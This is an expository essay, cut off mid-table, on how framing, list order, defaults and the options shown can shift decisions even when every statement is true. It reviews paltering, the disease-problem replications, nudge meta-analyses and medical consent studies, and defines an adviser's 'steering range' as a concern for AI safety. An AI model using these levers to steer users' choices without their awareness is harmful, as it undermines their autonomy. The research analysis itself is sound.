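# Framing, ordering and default effects as levers for an honest adviser

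## What can an adviser still choose when every statement must be true?

People often decide differently when the same facts are presented differently. Their decisions can change with the wording (a framing effect), an item's position in a list (an order effect), or which option takes effect if they do nothing (a default effect). Psychologists, economists and political scientists have measured all three, mostly to understand human judgement or to improve public programmes. These effects also matter for advice, because an honest adviser, meaning a person or an AI system that makes no false statement, still has to choose how to present what is true, and that choice may affect the decision.

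A patient with operable lung cancer may have to choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. More people die early with surgery, but more are alive after five years, so sensible people can disagree about which to choose. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) reports a study in which 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined having lung cancer and made this kind of choice.

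An adviser who may not change those numbers can still choose, among other things, how to word them. The five-year result of surgery can be given as 34 people alive or as 66 dead. Carleton College's *Options for treating a cancer* mixes the two descriptions in two versions, both using only accurate figures. One version counts survivors for surgery and deaths for radiation, which puts "34 alive" next to "78 dead". The other does the reverse and puts "66 dead" next to "22 alive".

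The adviser also chooses the order. Either treatment can come first, and the adviser can begin with the treatment period, where radiation looks better (100 survivors against 90), or with the five-year mark, where surgery does. The adviser can set a default by saying, "I will book the surgeon for Tuesday unless you would rather not." Finally, the adviser decides which options to show, and could add the same course of radiation at a hospital two hours further away. Hardly anyone would want it, but it would make the nearby course look better by comparison.

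An adviser who must say only true things can still choose four things: the wording, the order, the default and the set of options shown. Choice architecture is the way options are laid out for someone who has to choose. In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as a change in that layout that predictably alters behaviour without removing any option or changing the incentives much. An adviser can avoid setting a default by making the patient pick, which is called an active choice, but still has to choose the words and which treatment to mention first.

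### Lies, palters and omissions

Choosing how to frame and order true statements, or which option to make the default, is not lying. It also differs from paltering, which is using true statements to create a false belief. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, or asserting something false, and from lying by omission, or passively failing to disclose something relevant. One of its examples is a used car that failed to start twice in the past year. If a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, a seller who answers "never" lies by commission. A seller who truthfully answers that it drives very smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit is paltering. If the buyer merely remarks that the car seems never to have had trouble, and the seller doesn't correct them, the seller lies by omission.

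People palter (mislead with true statements) more readily than they lie. Rogers and colleagues had 550 online participants play the seller for a possible one-dollar bonus. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of a sale. Some participants could instead lie for an 80% chance, and 55% did. Others could instead palter for only a 60% chance, and 71% did. In a separate survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said the same of outright lies. The survey deserves more caution than the experiment because Francesca Gino, some of whose other work faces allegations of fabricated data, reportedly helped to collect its data. In *Living #49*, part of the Many Co-Authors project to trace who handled the data in Gino's co-written papers, three of her four co-authors on this paper state that she helped to collect data for the survey and for no other study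 in it.

Targets judge paltering more harshly than palterers do, and once they learn the truth, they judge it about as harshly as a lie. People also think worse of a palter that answers a direct question than of one the speaker volunteers, and advisers spend most of their time answering direct questions.

Paltering differs from the four levers because it leaves the listener with a false belief, as it does the car buyer. The patient who hears that 34 of 100 surgical patients are alive at five years believes nothing false, and can work out the 66 deaths by subtraction. If the wording still affects the choice, it does so without misleading the patient about the facts. The distinction is less clear for the version that mixes survivors with deaths, because a patient who skips the subtraction may well overestimate the difference between the treatments.

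Leaving out a material fact is a different fault. If the adviser says that everyone survives radiation treatment but never gives the five-year figures, the patient has fewer facts, and careful wording or ordering can't make up for that. A fair test of presentation therefore holds the material facts constant. Changing the set of options can break this rule, since dropping a treatment that the patient might have wanted is an omission. Adding an option that almost nobody wants is a cleaner test of presentation because it leaves nothing out.

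### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, define the idea formally. In standard theory, a person is completely described by a choice function, which gives the option they pick from any set A of available options. Salant and Rubinstein add a frame, f, so that c(A, f) is the option the person picks from A under frame f. A frame is something the person can observe that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of names on a ballot and an online shop's default. A fully consistent chooser would pick the same option from A under every f.

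One of their examples shows how a default can change a choice. A person attaches a value u(x) to each option and a bonus β(x) to whichever option is the default. The person keeps default x if u(x) + β(x) is at least as large as the value of every other option, and otherwise takes the option with the highest u. Suppose a patient values radiation at 12 and surgery at 10, with a bonus of 3. If radiation is the default, the patient has radiation. If surgery is the default, its total of 13 beats 12 and the patient has surgery. With a bonus of only 1, the patient has radiation under either default.

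For lists, Salant and Rubinstein use Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people look for an option that is good enough. The person reads down the list and takes the first option whose value exceeds a fixed threshold, or the last option if none does. With a threshold of 9, both treatments pass, so the patient takes whichever the adviser mentioned first.

Now collect every option that the person would choose from A under at least one frame:

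C(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some frame f}

C(A) is the set of options that a person would choose from A under at least one frame. If it has one member, changing the frame cannot change the choice. If it has two, whoever sets the frame decides between them. An observer who sees what people choose, but not the frames, learns only C(A). Salant and Rubinstein show that any pattern of varying choices can come from some frame-dependent chooser, so choices alone will not reveal whether frames produced the variation. An auditor therefore needs a record of how the adviser presented the options as well as what the clients chose.

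Choosing which options to show differs from the other levers because it changes A and leaves f alone. Consistency here also requires what Salant and Rubinstein call property α, which says that a person who chooses an option from a large set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. A patient who picks radiation when the distant hospital is on the list, and surgery when it is not, violates this property.

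Salant and Rubinstein also warn against treating everything as a frame. Their model excludes information that bears on the merits of the options, and defaults and top positions often convey such information. If the patient reasonably takes "I will book the surgeon" as a sign that the doctor thinks surgery is better, going along with it may be rational. Experiments do not always separate this kind of inference from a pure framing effect.

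Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) present a newer model in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, in which a sender chooses a framing, such as a slogan, before learning the facts, and also controls a signal that depends on the facts. The framing sets the receiver's starting belief, which the receiver then updates on the signal by the ordinary rules of probability. The case in which the signals stay fixed and only the framing varies comes closest to an honest adviser. In that case, a small shift in the receiver's belief can make the sender's expected payoff jump, because the receiver's action changes only when the belief crosses the point of indifference. The default example works the same way, since a frame can move only people who were nearly undecided.

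### The steering range

Since nobody can say for certain how a given user will respond to a given presentation, the useful quantity is a probability. Fix the material facts and pick a target option t. Let P(t | p) be the probability that a user chooses t under truthful presentation p, where p covers all four levers. The adviser's steering range for t is

R(t) = highest P(t | p) − lowest P(t | p)

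taken over all truthful presentations. Steering means choosing p in order to move the decision towards t.

Suppose that 45% of users choose surgery under the least favourable truthful presentation and 55% under the most favourable. Across a million users, that difference of 10 percentage points is the difference between 450,000 and 550,000 surgeries, so up to 100,000 decisions depend on the presentation. Reaching that limit requires moving from one extreme to the other. An adviser who switches to the most favourable presentation from one under which 50% choose surgery changes 50,000 decisions.

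Most experiments compare just two presentations, so they tend to understate the range of outcomes an adviser can produce. Averaging across users can also hide part of that range. Suppose half the users choose surgery 60% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, while the other half show the opposite pattern. The average is 55% either way, so an experimenter would report no order effect. An adviser who could tell the two groups apart could still raise the rate to 60% or lower it to 50% by choosing the order for each group.

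AI safety researchers care about the steering range because a system that only answers questions still affects the world through what its users then do. The steering range measures how much of this influence remains when all the answers are true.

### Reading the evidence

Effects on choices are easiest to compare in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. The same effect sounds larger as a relative increase. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) reports that the average nudge in a sample of journal articles raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points. Take-up in the control groups averaged 26.0%, so the same result is also a 33.5% increase.

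Psychologists often report Cohen's d instead, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. To turn d into points, picture each person as having a leaning towards or away from an option, and choosing it when the leaning is positive. If leanings follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation is π/√3 in its basic form, then a shift of d standard deviations multiplies the odds of choosing the option by a fixed factor:

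log odds ratio = d × π/√3 ≈ 1.81 × d

An effect of d = 0.2 corresponds to a log odds ratio of 0.36, or an odds ratio of 1.44. It changes even odds to 1.44 to 1, which raises the share of people choosing the option from 50% to 59%. The gain is smaller when few people would have chosen the option otherwise.

| Cohen's d | Odds ratio | Gain from a 50% start | Gain from a 10% start |
|---|---|---|---|
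| 0.04 | 1.08 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 9 points | 4 points |
| 0.43 | 2.18 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 3.56 | 28 points | 18 points |

The conversion is approximate, and d can be misleading. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces one extreme value, d = 3.08, to a cafeteria study of portion size. Many diners finished the whole dish and got the same maximum score, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated d. The effect was about 0.80 when measured by the calories in the whole meal.

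Random assignment lets a researcher attribute a difference in outcomes to the presentation. California's Secretary of State draws a random order of the alphabet before each election, and local ballots list candidates in that order. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, used this natural experiment to study 7,846 local races. Unlike a laboratory study, it involved real candidates competing for real offices. The candidate listed first would have won 50.3% of the time by chance alone but actually won 55.1%, or 4.8 points more.

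Publication bias inflates published estimates of these effects, because journals prefer statistically significant results and researchers often don't write up the rest. DellaVigna and Linos were able to measure the problem because two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies, gave them the results of every trial they had run. Across 126 of those trials, with over 23 million people, the average nudge added 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in journal articles. Selection can produce such a gap largely because the journal trials were small, with a median treatment group of 484 people. By the usual formulas, a trial with that much statistical power reaches significance only when its estimate exceeds roughly 4.4 points, so if the true effect is 1.4, the trials that reach significance do so mostly by chance. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about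 one in ten trials with no significant result gets published. In the 2022 journal version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. Their comparison excludes changes of default, which tend to have larger effects, so the 1.4-point average doesn't apply to them.

Researchers dispute how much of the measured effect of nudges remains after correction for publication bias. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies and found that correction reduced the average effect from d = 0.43 to 0.04. For a choice otherwise split evenly, that is a fall from about 19 percentage points to about 2. Replication Index objects that the correction assumes true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91%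 of the estimates in the collection are positive, an average near zero would then require many unpublished negative effects. The data are equally consistent with most nudges doing very little and a few doing a lot. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) covered 6,327 randomised trials, including trials of financial incentives and training as well as nudges. Their average effect dropped from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, and the effects still varied by about twice that amount from case to case.

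Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, go further and argue that averages of this kind are often meaningless because they combine results that aren't sensibly comparable. Their objection is fair when the question is what an honest adviser can do, because a mean across reminder letters, lunch portions and defaults doesn't measure the strength of any one lever. Maier and colleagues' own results already differ by type of nudge. The corrected evidence counts against any average effect for nudges that supply information. It is undecided for nudges that change the structure of the choice, a group that includes defaults, where the corrected average is 0.12 with an interval from zero to 0.43.

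## How much does describing an outcome as a gain or a loss change choices?

The best-known experiment on wording concerns an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read a gain frame, which counts the people saved:

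- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Another group read a loss frame, which counts the dead:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

Programs A and C are the same program described in different words, and so are B and D. All four leave 200 people alive on average. In the gain frame, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the loss frame. Because the two groups were comparable, the gap of 50 percentage points implies that at least half of such people would choose differently depending on the wording. Preferring certainty or the gamble is a matter of taste, but stable tastes would not produce a majority for certainty under one wording and a majority for the gamble under the other.

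The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which the options differ in how risky they are. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) follows a standard typology that separates it from attribute framing and goal framing. Attribute framing describes one feature of something positively or negatively, such as calling ground beef 80% lean or 20% fat, or giving a treatment's survival rate or its death rate. Goal framing recommends an action by describing either what people gain by taking it or what they lose by not taking it. Communication researchers also use "framing" for stressing different considerations, such as presenting aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. That kind of emphasis changes the reasons given as well as the words, so studying it reveals little about the effect of wording when the facts stay fixed.

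### Size and replication

Most later experiments have found the same pattern at roughly half the original size. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of over 100 studies, with about 30,000 participants, estimated the average framing effect at d = 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it in 2018, correcting for publication bias, and the estimate rose to 0.52. Such corrections usually lower an average, as they did for nudges, so selective publication is unlikely to explain the effect.

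Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, avoided the problem by reporting every result. In this project, known as Many Labs 1, they gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples. The combined effect was d = 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original study. By the logistic conversion, 0.60 corresponds to the difference between 37% and 63%, or about 27 points. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples. Its size was about the same online as in the laboratory, and about the same in the United States as elsewhere.

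Other studies with large samples report percentages directly. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports answers to the problem across 42 countries, from a survey run during the pandemic. *Online panels in social science research* compares two pools of online participants, Mechanical Turk and Prime Panels. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but they showed the same effect as everyone else. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) gave both versions to the same people, one after the other.

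| Source | Certain option, gain frame | Certain option, loss frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Over 40 similar studies, in Kühberger | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| COVIDiSTRESS, 42 countries | 66.2% | 36.5% | 29.7 points |
| *Online panels*, Mechanical Turk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 32.7 points |
| *Online panels*, Prime Panels | 63.7% | 37.1% | 26.6 points |
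| McKenzie and colleagues, same people, both versions | 71% | 55% | 16 points |

The last row is the most surprising. It covers only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly demanding comprehension check, and about 20% of them showed the framing effect across their two answers, even though they could have noticed they were answering the same question twice. Inattention is a poor explanation, given that they had passed the check.

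The effect sometimes fails to appear. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, rewrote the problem as a choice about loosening COVID restrictions and put it to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Choices differed by only about 5 points between the frames, which was not significant. The gain frame was unusual in referring to saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes the other 400 harder to overlook. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 people who knew someone who had died of COVID. This weakly suggests that people don't resist framing just because the subject is real to them, though the group was too small for the result to be significant. Gaines also collected 11 estimates from other experiments during the pandemic, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure.

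The follow-up project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), repeated a different problem from the 1981 paper, one that involves no choice between gains and losses. Participants decided whether to travel to another branch of a shop for a fixed discount. Among 7,228 participants, 49% would travel when the discount was on the cheaper of two items and 32% when it was on the more expensive one. The original figures were 68% and 29%. This is good evidence that people judge a saving against the price of the item. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result among four successful replications of the paper, but it is not further evidence that describing an outcome as a gain or a loss changes choices.

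### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with their 1979 prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" can lead readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "die" can lead them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. Each additional life saved or lost adds a little less than the one before, so the step from 0 to 200 feels larger than the step from 400 to 600.

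In 1992 they estimated the curve from people's choices between gambles:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The full theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. Leaving the probabilities as they are keeps the arithmetic simple and is enough to produce the effect. In the gain frame, the values are:

- Certain option: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- Gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

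The certain option is worth more, so people should take it. In the loss frame, before multiplying by 2.25, the losses weigh:

- Certain option: 400^0.88 ≈ 195
- Gamble: 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 186

Here the larger number is the worse one, so people should gamble. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Loss aversion is often used to explain framing, but in this calculation the factor multiplies both losses equally and cannot affect which is larger, so the reversal comes from the curvature alone.

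The calculation predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Taken literally, it implies that everybody would choose the certain option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. Kühberger points out that the theory has no account of error, so it cannot predict figures such as 72% or 22%.

Decision weights matter most when the odds are extreme. The 1992 version of the theory implies that the usual pattern should reverse at low probabilities, with people gambling for an unlikely gain and playing safe against an unlikely loss. Kühberger and colleagues looked for that reversal in a 1999 meta-analysis and did not find it. But the framing effect is largest when the gamble has a moderate chance of success and smaller, though still sizeable, when the chance is close to 0 or 1. No leading theory accounts for every feature of this pattern.

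### What the descriptions leave out

Both frames describe the gamble in full but the certain option only in part. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, and "400 people will die" omits the survivors. In prospect theory this should hardly matter. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) notes that an outcome of zero has a value of zero in the theory, so leaving out the "saving nobody" part of the gamble would not change the gamble's value.

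Fuzzy-trace theory makes that half the source of the effect. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, use the theory to explain risky choices by their gist, meaning the simple, qualitative sense that people take from information alongside the exact numbers. In the gain frame, the gist of the certain option is that some people will be saved, and the gist of the gamble is that some will be saved or none will. Saving some beats saving none, so people choose certainty. In the loss frame, the gist is that some people will die, against some dying or none dying. Since none dying is better than some dying, people gamble. (Query theory, by contrast, traces framing effects to the reasons that come to mind first.)

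The two theories therefore disagree about what happens when readers see only half of the gamble's description. If that half is "a one-third chance of saving all 600" or "a two-thirds chance that 600 will die", readers have no "none" to compare with "some", so fuzzy-trace theory predicts no framing effect. If it is the half about nobody being saved or nobody dying, only the contrast between some and none remains, so the theory predicts a larger effect.

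The psychologist David Mandel suggested instead that people ordinarily read such numbers as minimums. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the certain option may be better than it looks, and if "400 people will die" means at least 400, it may be worse. Someone who reads the numbers this way could sensibly choose A and reject C. Mandel tested this by adding "exactly" to the descriptions. With the original wording, 58% chose the certain option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", the shares were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But there were only about 38 people in each condition, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

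In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per condition and still found a strong framing effect when the wording included "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had already been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration. Among 250 students over the two most recent years, 63% chose the certain option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. McKenzie and colleagues add that an "at least" reading makes little sense for gambles over fixed sums of money, where framing effects also appear. Mandel's reading may explain part of the effect in some samples, but it cannot explain all of it.

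Adding "exactly" makes the number precise, but the two frames still don't match, because one mentions only survivors and the other only deaths. DeKay and Dou (2024) tested the effect of this mismatch in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. They described each option by its good side, its bad side or both, which gave nine pairs of descriptions in each frame and 81 ways to compare a gain version with a loss version. Across 906 online participants and 521 students, the wording could enlarge, remove or reverse the framing effect. A framing effect remained after they accounted for which sides each description mentioned. It also appeared when both options had complete descriptions, though only 97 people took part in that comparison.

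That last result contradicted several earlier studies, so DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults recruited to resemble the population in most respects. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, with the options in random order. The table gives the share who chose the gamble, pooled over the four topics.

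| Wording | Gain frame | Loss frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: half of the certain option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| Standard, without the gamble's "none" half | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 points |
| Standard, with only the gamble's "none" half | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 points |
| Certain option by negation ("400 not saved", "200 do not die") | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 points |

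The third and fourth rows favour fuzzy-trace theory over prospect theory. Removing the "none" half of the gamble eliminated the usual effect, and removing the other half tripled it. The second row fits fuzzy-trace theory less well, because the theory predicts no difference between complete descriptions. That comparison included 477 people and found a clearly significant difference of about 10 points, which appeared whichever option came first. Most of the earlier studies that found no difference had fewer than 100 participants, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

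About 10 of the 24 points therefore remain when both options are fully described. DeKay suggests that this remainder comes from the strength of the words, since the same 400 people are "not saved" in the complete gain description but "die" in the complete loss description. His best-fitting model builds on the explicated valence account, in which people prefer the option with the more positive description. In the model, a purely good description scores +1, a purely bad one −1 and a balanced one 0, but negations such as "not saved" count as much milder than −1. A complete description of the certain option then scores slightly positive in the gain frame (+0.39) and slightly negative in the loss frame (−0.39), and the leftover effect disappears from the model. DeKay had not specified this version in advance, though it also fitted the 2024 data better than other versions of the same account.

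The statements behind the 71-point difference are true but omit information. A reader who learns only that there is a two-thirds chance of saving nobody cannot be sure what happens the rest of the time. In the standard wording, the reader can work out the missing number by subtracting from the total at risk, as the cancer patient could, so the 24-point difference is closer to an effect of presentation alone. An adviser who spells out everything can still shift choices by about 10 points by choosing between "saved" and "die".

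### Frames as information

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that two logically equivalent statements can give a listener different information. Speakers don't pick their words at random, so their choice can reveal, or "leak", what they know or think. Sher and McKenzie therefore dispute the usual objection to framing effects, which is that equivalent descriptions should lead to equivalent choices.

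McKenzie and colleagues present evidence that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. When the experimenter then asked for "a half-empty cup", they tended to hand over the one that had started full. In another, participants described a research team that had succeeded in 30 of 50 projects, and they mentioned successes more often if they had first read that the team was impressive. In an earlier study, participants playing research supervisors had given such a team a larger budget when its record was described as 30 successes than when it was described as 20 failures. If speakers describe good teams by their successes, those participants were responding to wording that normally does indicate a team's quality.

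An experiment by Leong and colleagues shows that such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. One group rated a basketball player described as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and gave higher ratings after "made". Another group read the same descriptions and guessed how a typical player performs, and their guesses were lower after "made". A third group saw both percentages, along with one of these guesses as background. Their ratings differed in the same way, even though they had seen no frame. The effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well, and so had less need to guess what was typical. But those people were as susceptible as anyone else to framing in a medical example that gave either survival or death rates.

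This is a good defence of many responses to attribute frames. It is much weaker for the disease problem, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. Both programmes in that problem appear in the same frame, and nobody has shown why a speaker's decision to talk about lives saved should be evidence for the certain programme over the gamble.

The defence also depends on how the speaker chose the frame. When an experimenter assigns frames at random, they carry no information, and a listener who draws the usual inference is applying a sensible habit where it doesn't work. The case is worse if an adviser picks the frame to steer the listener. Suppose 85% of patients survive a treatment, most alternatives do better, and the adviser says "85% survive" to win consent. A patient who takes the positive wording as a sign of an above-average treatment has been misled by a true statement, which makes the adviser's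 framing a palter. An adviser can gain more from this kind of abuse when people generally have good reason to trust a speaker's wording.

McKenzie and colleagues have a second defence that does cover the disease problem. People may have no settled preference between guaranteeing that some survive and keeping a chance that everyone does. If so, neither choice is a mistake, and following the frame does them no harm by their own standards. But this gives the adviser more influence, because the wording determines the choice when the person's values leave it open.

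People disagree about whether framing should influence their choices. Kahneman and Tversky reported, without giving figures, that respondents who saw that their answers were inconsistent wished to be consistent. In two experiments by Deborah Frisch in 1993, between 47% and 69% of the people who had shown the effect on the disease problem said afterwards that the two versions deserved the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues asked about a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Although a pie chart had shown participants that the results were identical, just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of wording, so many people evidently treat an adviser's wording as part of the advice.

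### Weaker effects outside the disease problem

Not every change between positive and negative wording shifts choices by 25 points. For attribute framing, Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis, covering 25 studies of food. Positive wording improved people's attitudes to a product by d = 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05. The effect on intentions is about 2 points for an evenly split choice, using the logistic conversion. An adviser could therefore make an option sound much better while changing few people's plans. The effect also shrinks or vanishes when people can try the product.

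Goal framing has an even weaker effect. In meta-analyses of persuasive messages, the gain and loss versions differ by around d = 0.10, which is often indistinguishable from zero. In 24 randomised trials on cancer, the loss versions somewhat increased screening and other detection behaviour in the short run, but framing did not change attitudes or intentions.

Pay is a useful test because it involves real money and effort. In a loss-framed contract, an employer typically pays a bonus in advance and takes it back if the worker misses a target. Under an ordinary contract, the worker receives the same bonus only after meeting the target. Loss aversion suggests workers should try much harder to keep the money than to earn it. Kühberger cites an analysis of more than 600 estimates in which losses weighed about twice as much as gains.

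The difference in effort is small. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (2022) combines a meta-analysis with a new laboratory experiment. Across earlier studies, loss framing raised productivity by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, with averages of 0.33 in laboratory experiments and 0.02 in field experiments. Much of that gap probably came from poor measurement in the laboratory. The laboratory results showed signs of publication bias, many of the experiments were too small to measure the effect well, and the new experiment, which addressed these weaknesses, found 0.12. Most workers in the new experiment preferred the ordinary contract, and the gain was detectable only among the roughly 20% who preferred the loss-framed one.

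## Does the framing of risk change what patients consent to?

In the lung cancer study by McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), some participants read how many people were alive at each stage after surgery or radiation, and others read how many had died. Overall, 75% chose surgery with the survival wording and 58% with the mortality wording, according to *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021). Patients, students and physicians all chose surgery more often with the survival wording. *Puzzle*, an exercise on the website Statistics.com, gives figures of 84% and 50% that appear to be for the physicians, though it calls them surgeons and quotes only the early death rate.

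Describing outcomes in terms of survival made more people accept surgery, which carries a risk of immediate death. In the disease problem, by contrast, describing outcomes as lives saved made people avoid risk. McNeil and colleagues suggested that the difference between no deaths and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 survivors and 90, so the mortality wording draws attention to surgery's main drawback.

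Naming the treatments also made surgery more attractive, as did giving average life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at set dates. Both changed more than the wording. Patients who know a treatment is surgery can draw on what they already believe about it, and average life expectancy is a different fact from a five-year survival rate.

### Adding up the dead

Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much larger effect, with 81.3% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 20.0% under the mortality wording. Students of medicine and statistics showed the effect clearly, as did students of other subjects.

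However, many of those who read the mortality wording misunderstood it. Under that wording, 10 of 100 surgical patients die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. These totals are cumulative, but some students added them and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation. The correct five-year totals are 66 for surgery and 78 for radiation, so the error makes surgery look deadlier when radiation is. Hardly anyone would think to add the survival numbers, which fall from 90 to 68 to 34.

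In a second experiment with 180 students, the original wording again produced a large gap (64.4% against 22.2%). The framing effect disappeared among students who read a version that counted only the new deaths in each period: 10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five. Among earlier studies that also described deaths period by period, one found a framing effect and another did not.

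This is good evidence that misreading caused much of the effect in Milan. It is weaker evidence about 1982, because the original gap was less than a third as large and nobody can now ask those participants what they added up. The experiment is a warning to honest advisers that a list of correct numbers can leave someone with a false total.

### Why the reviews seem to disagree

By 2003, reviewers had collected 40 experiments on framing in health decisions. People were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival as when they read about mortality (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). If half would choose surgery with the mortality wording, about three-quarters would choose it with the survival wording. The effect was less obvious for immunisation and for health behaviours. It was also less convincing, though still present, in the better studies and in studies of actual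 decisions.

Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, which covered 35 studies with 16,342 participants, concluded that framing may have little if any consistent effect on what health consumers do. This seems to contradict the idea that framing changes what patients consent to. The table gives the results closest to a decision, with a rough conversion to percentage points for an evenly split choice. Positive numbers favour the positive wording.

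| Type of framing and outcome | Studies | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute framing, persuasiveness | 11 | 0.07 (−0.23 to 0.37) | 3 (−10 to 16) |
| Attribute framing, behaviour | 1 | 0.09 (−0.14 to 0.31) | 4 (−6 to 14) |
| Goal framing, behaviour | 16 | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.03) | −3 (−7 to 1) |

Most of the evidence on behaviour therefore concerns goal framing, as in messages that urge people to go for screening, and it makes a large average effect of goal framing unlikely. Survival and death rates are examples of attribute framing. Cochrane had only one study of attribute framing's effect on behaviour, and its interval still allows an effect of 14 points. The surgery result and the Cochrane result therefore mostly concern different questions. Cochrane's searches also ended in October 2007, and the studies differed in ways the reviewers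 could not explain.

According to *Presenting Risk Information*, an older review, most framing studies took place in laboratories, mainly with undergraduates, and there is evidence that framing works differently in clinics. A student imagining cancer has only a paragraph to go on, while a patient usually has a doctor's recommendation, time to ask questions and often a relative's advice.

Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, studied 100 patients and physicians making real decisions about further treatment for breast cancer. They expected negative framing to push patients towards more aggressive treatment, but found no significant link between framing and either the treatment chosen or whether patients took their doctor's advice. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks, because the physicians had settled routines and tended to frame outcomes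 in similar ways, which left little variation to study, and the researchers did not assign the wording at random.

There is even less evidence on consent to clinical trials. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* (Coyle, Gillies and colleagues, 2020) found only seven relevant studies, all about imaginary trials, and no consensus on how the presentation of risk affects willingness to take part. *Informed consent and risk communication challenges in antimicrobial clinical trials* (Shou, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) cites an online experiment with 1,067 people in Britain in which the framing and format of a consent form could change how risky a trial seemed without changing consent.

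### The same drug described as a small or a large improvement

Survival and mortality are only two ways to describe a treatment's benefit. Researchers in Geneva tested several in postal surveys of 1,431 practising doctors and 1,121 people who had recently been in hospital. Everyone read about a trial in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but caused more digestive side effects, and then judged how the two drugs compared. The researchers randomly assigned each person one description of the result. The table gives the share who rated the new drug as better.

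| Description of the result | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Relative reduction: mortality lower by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
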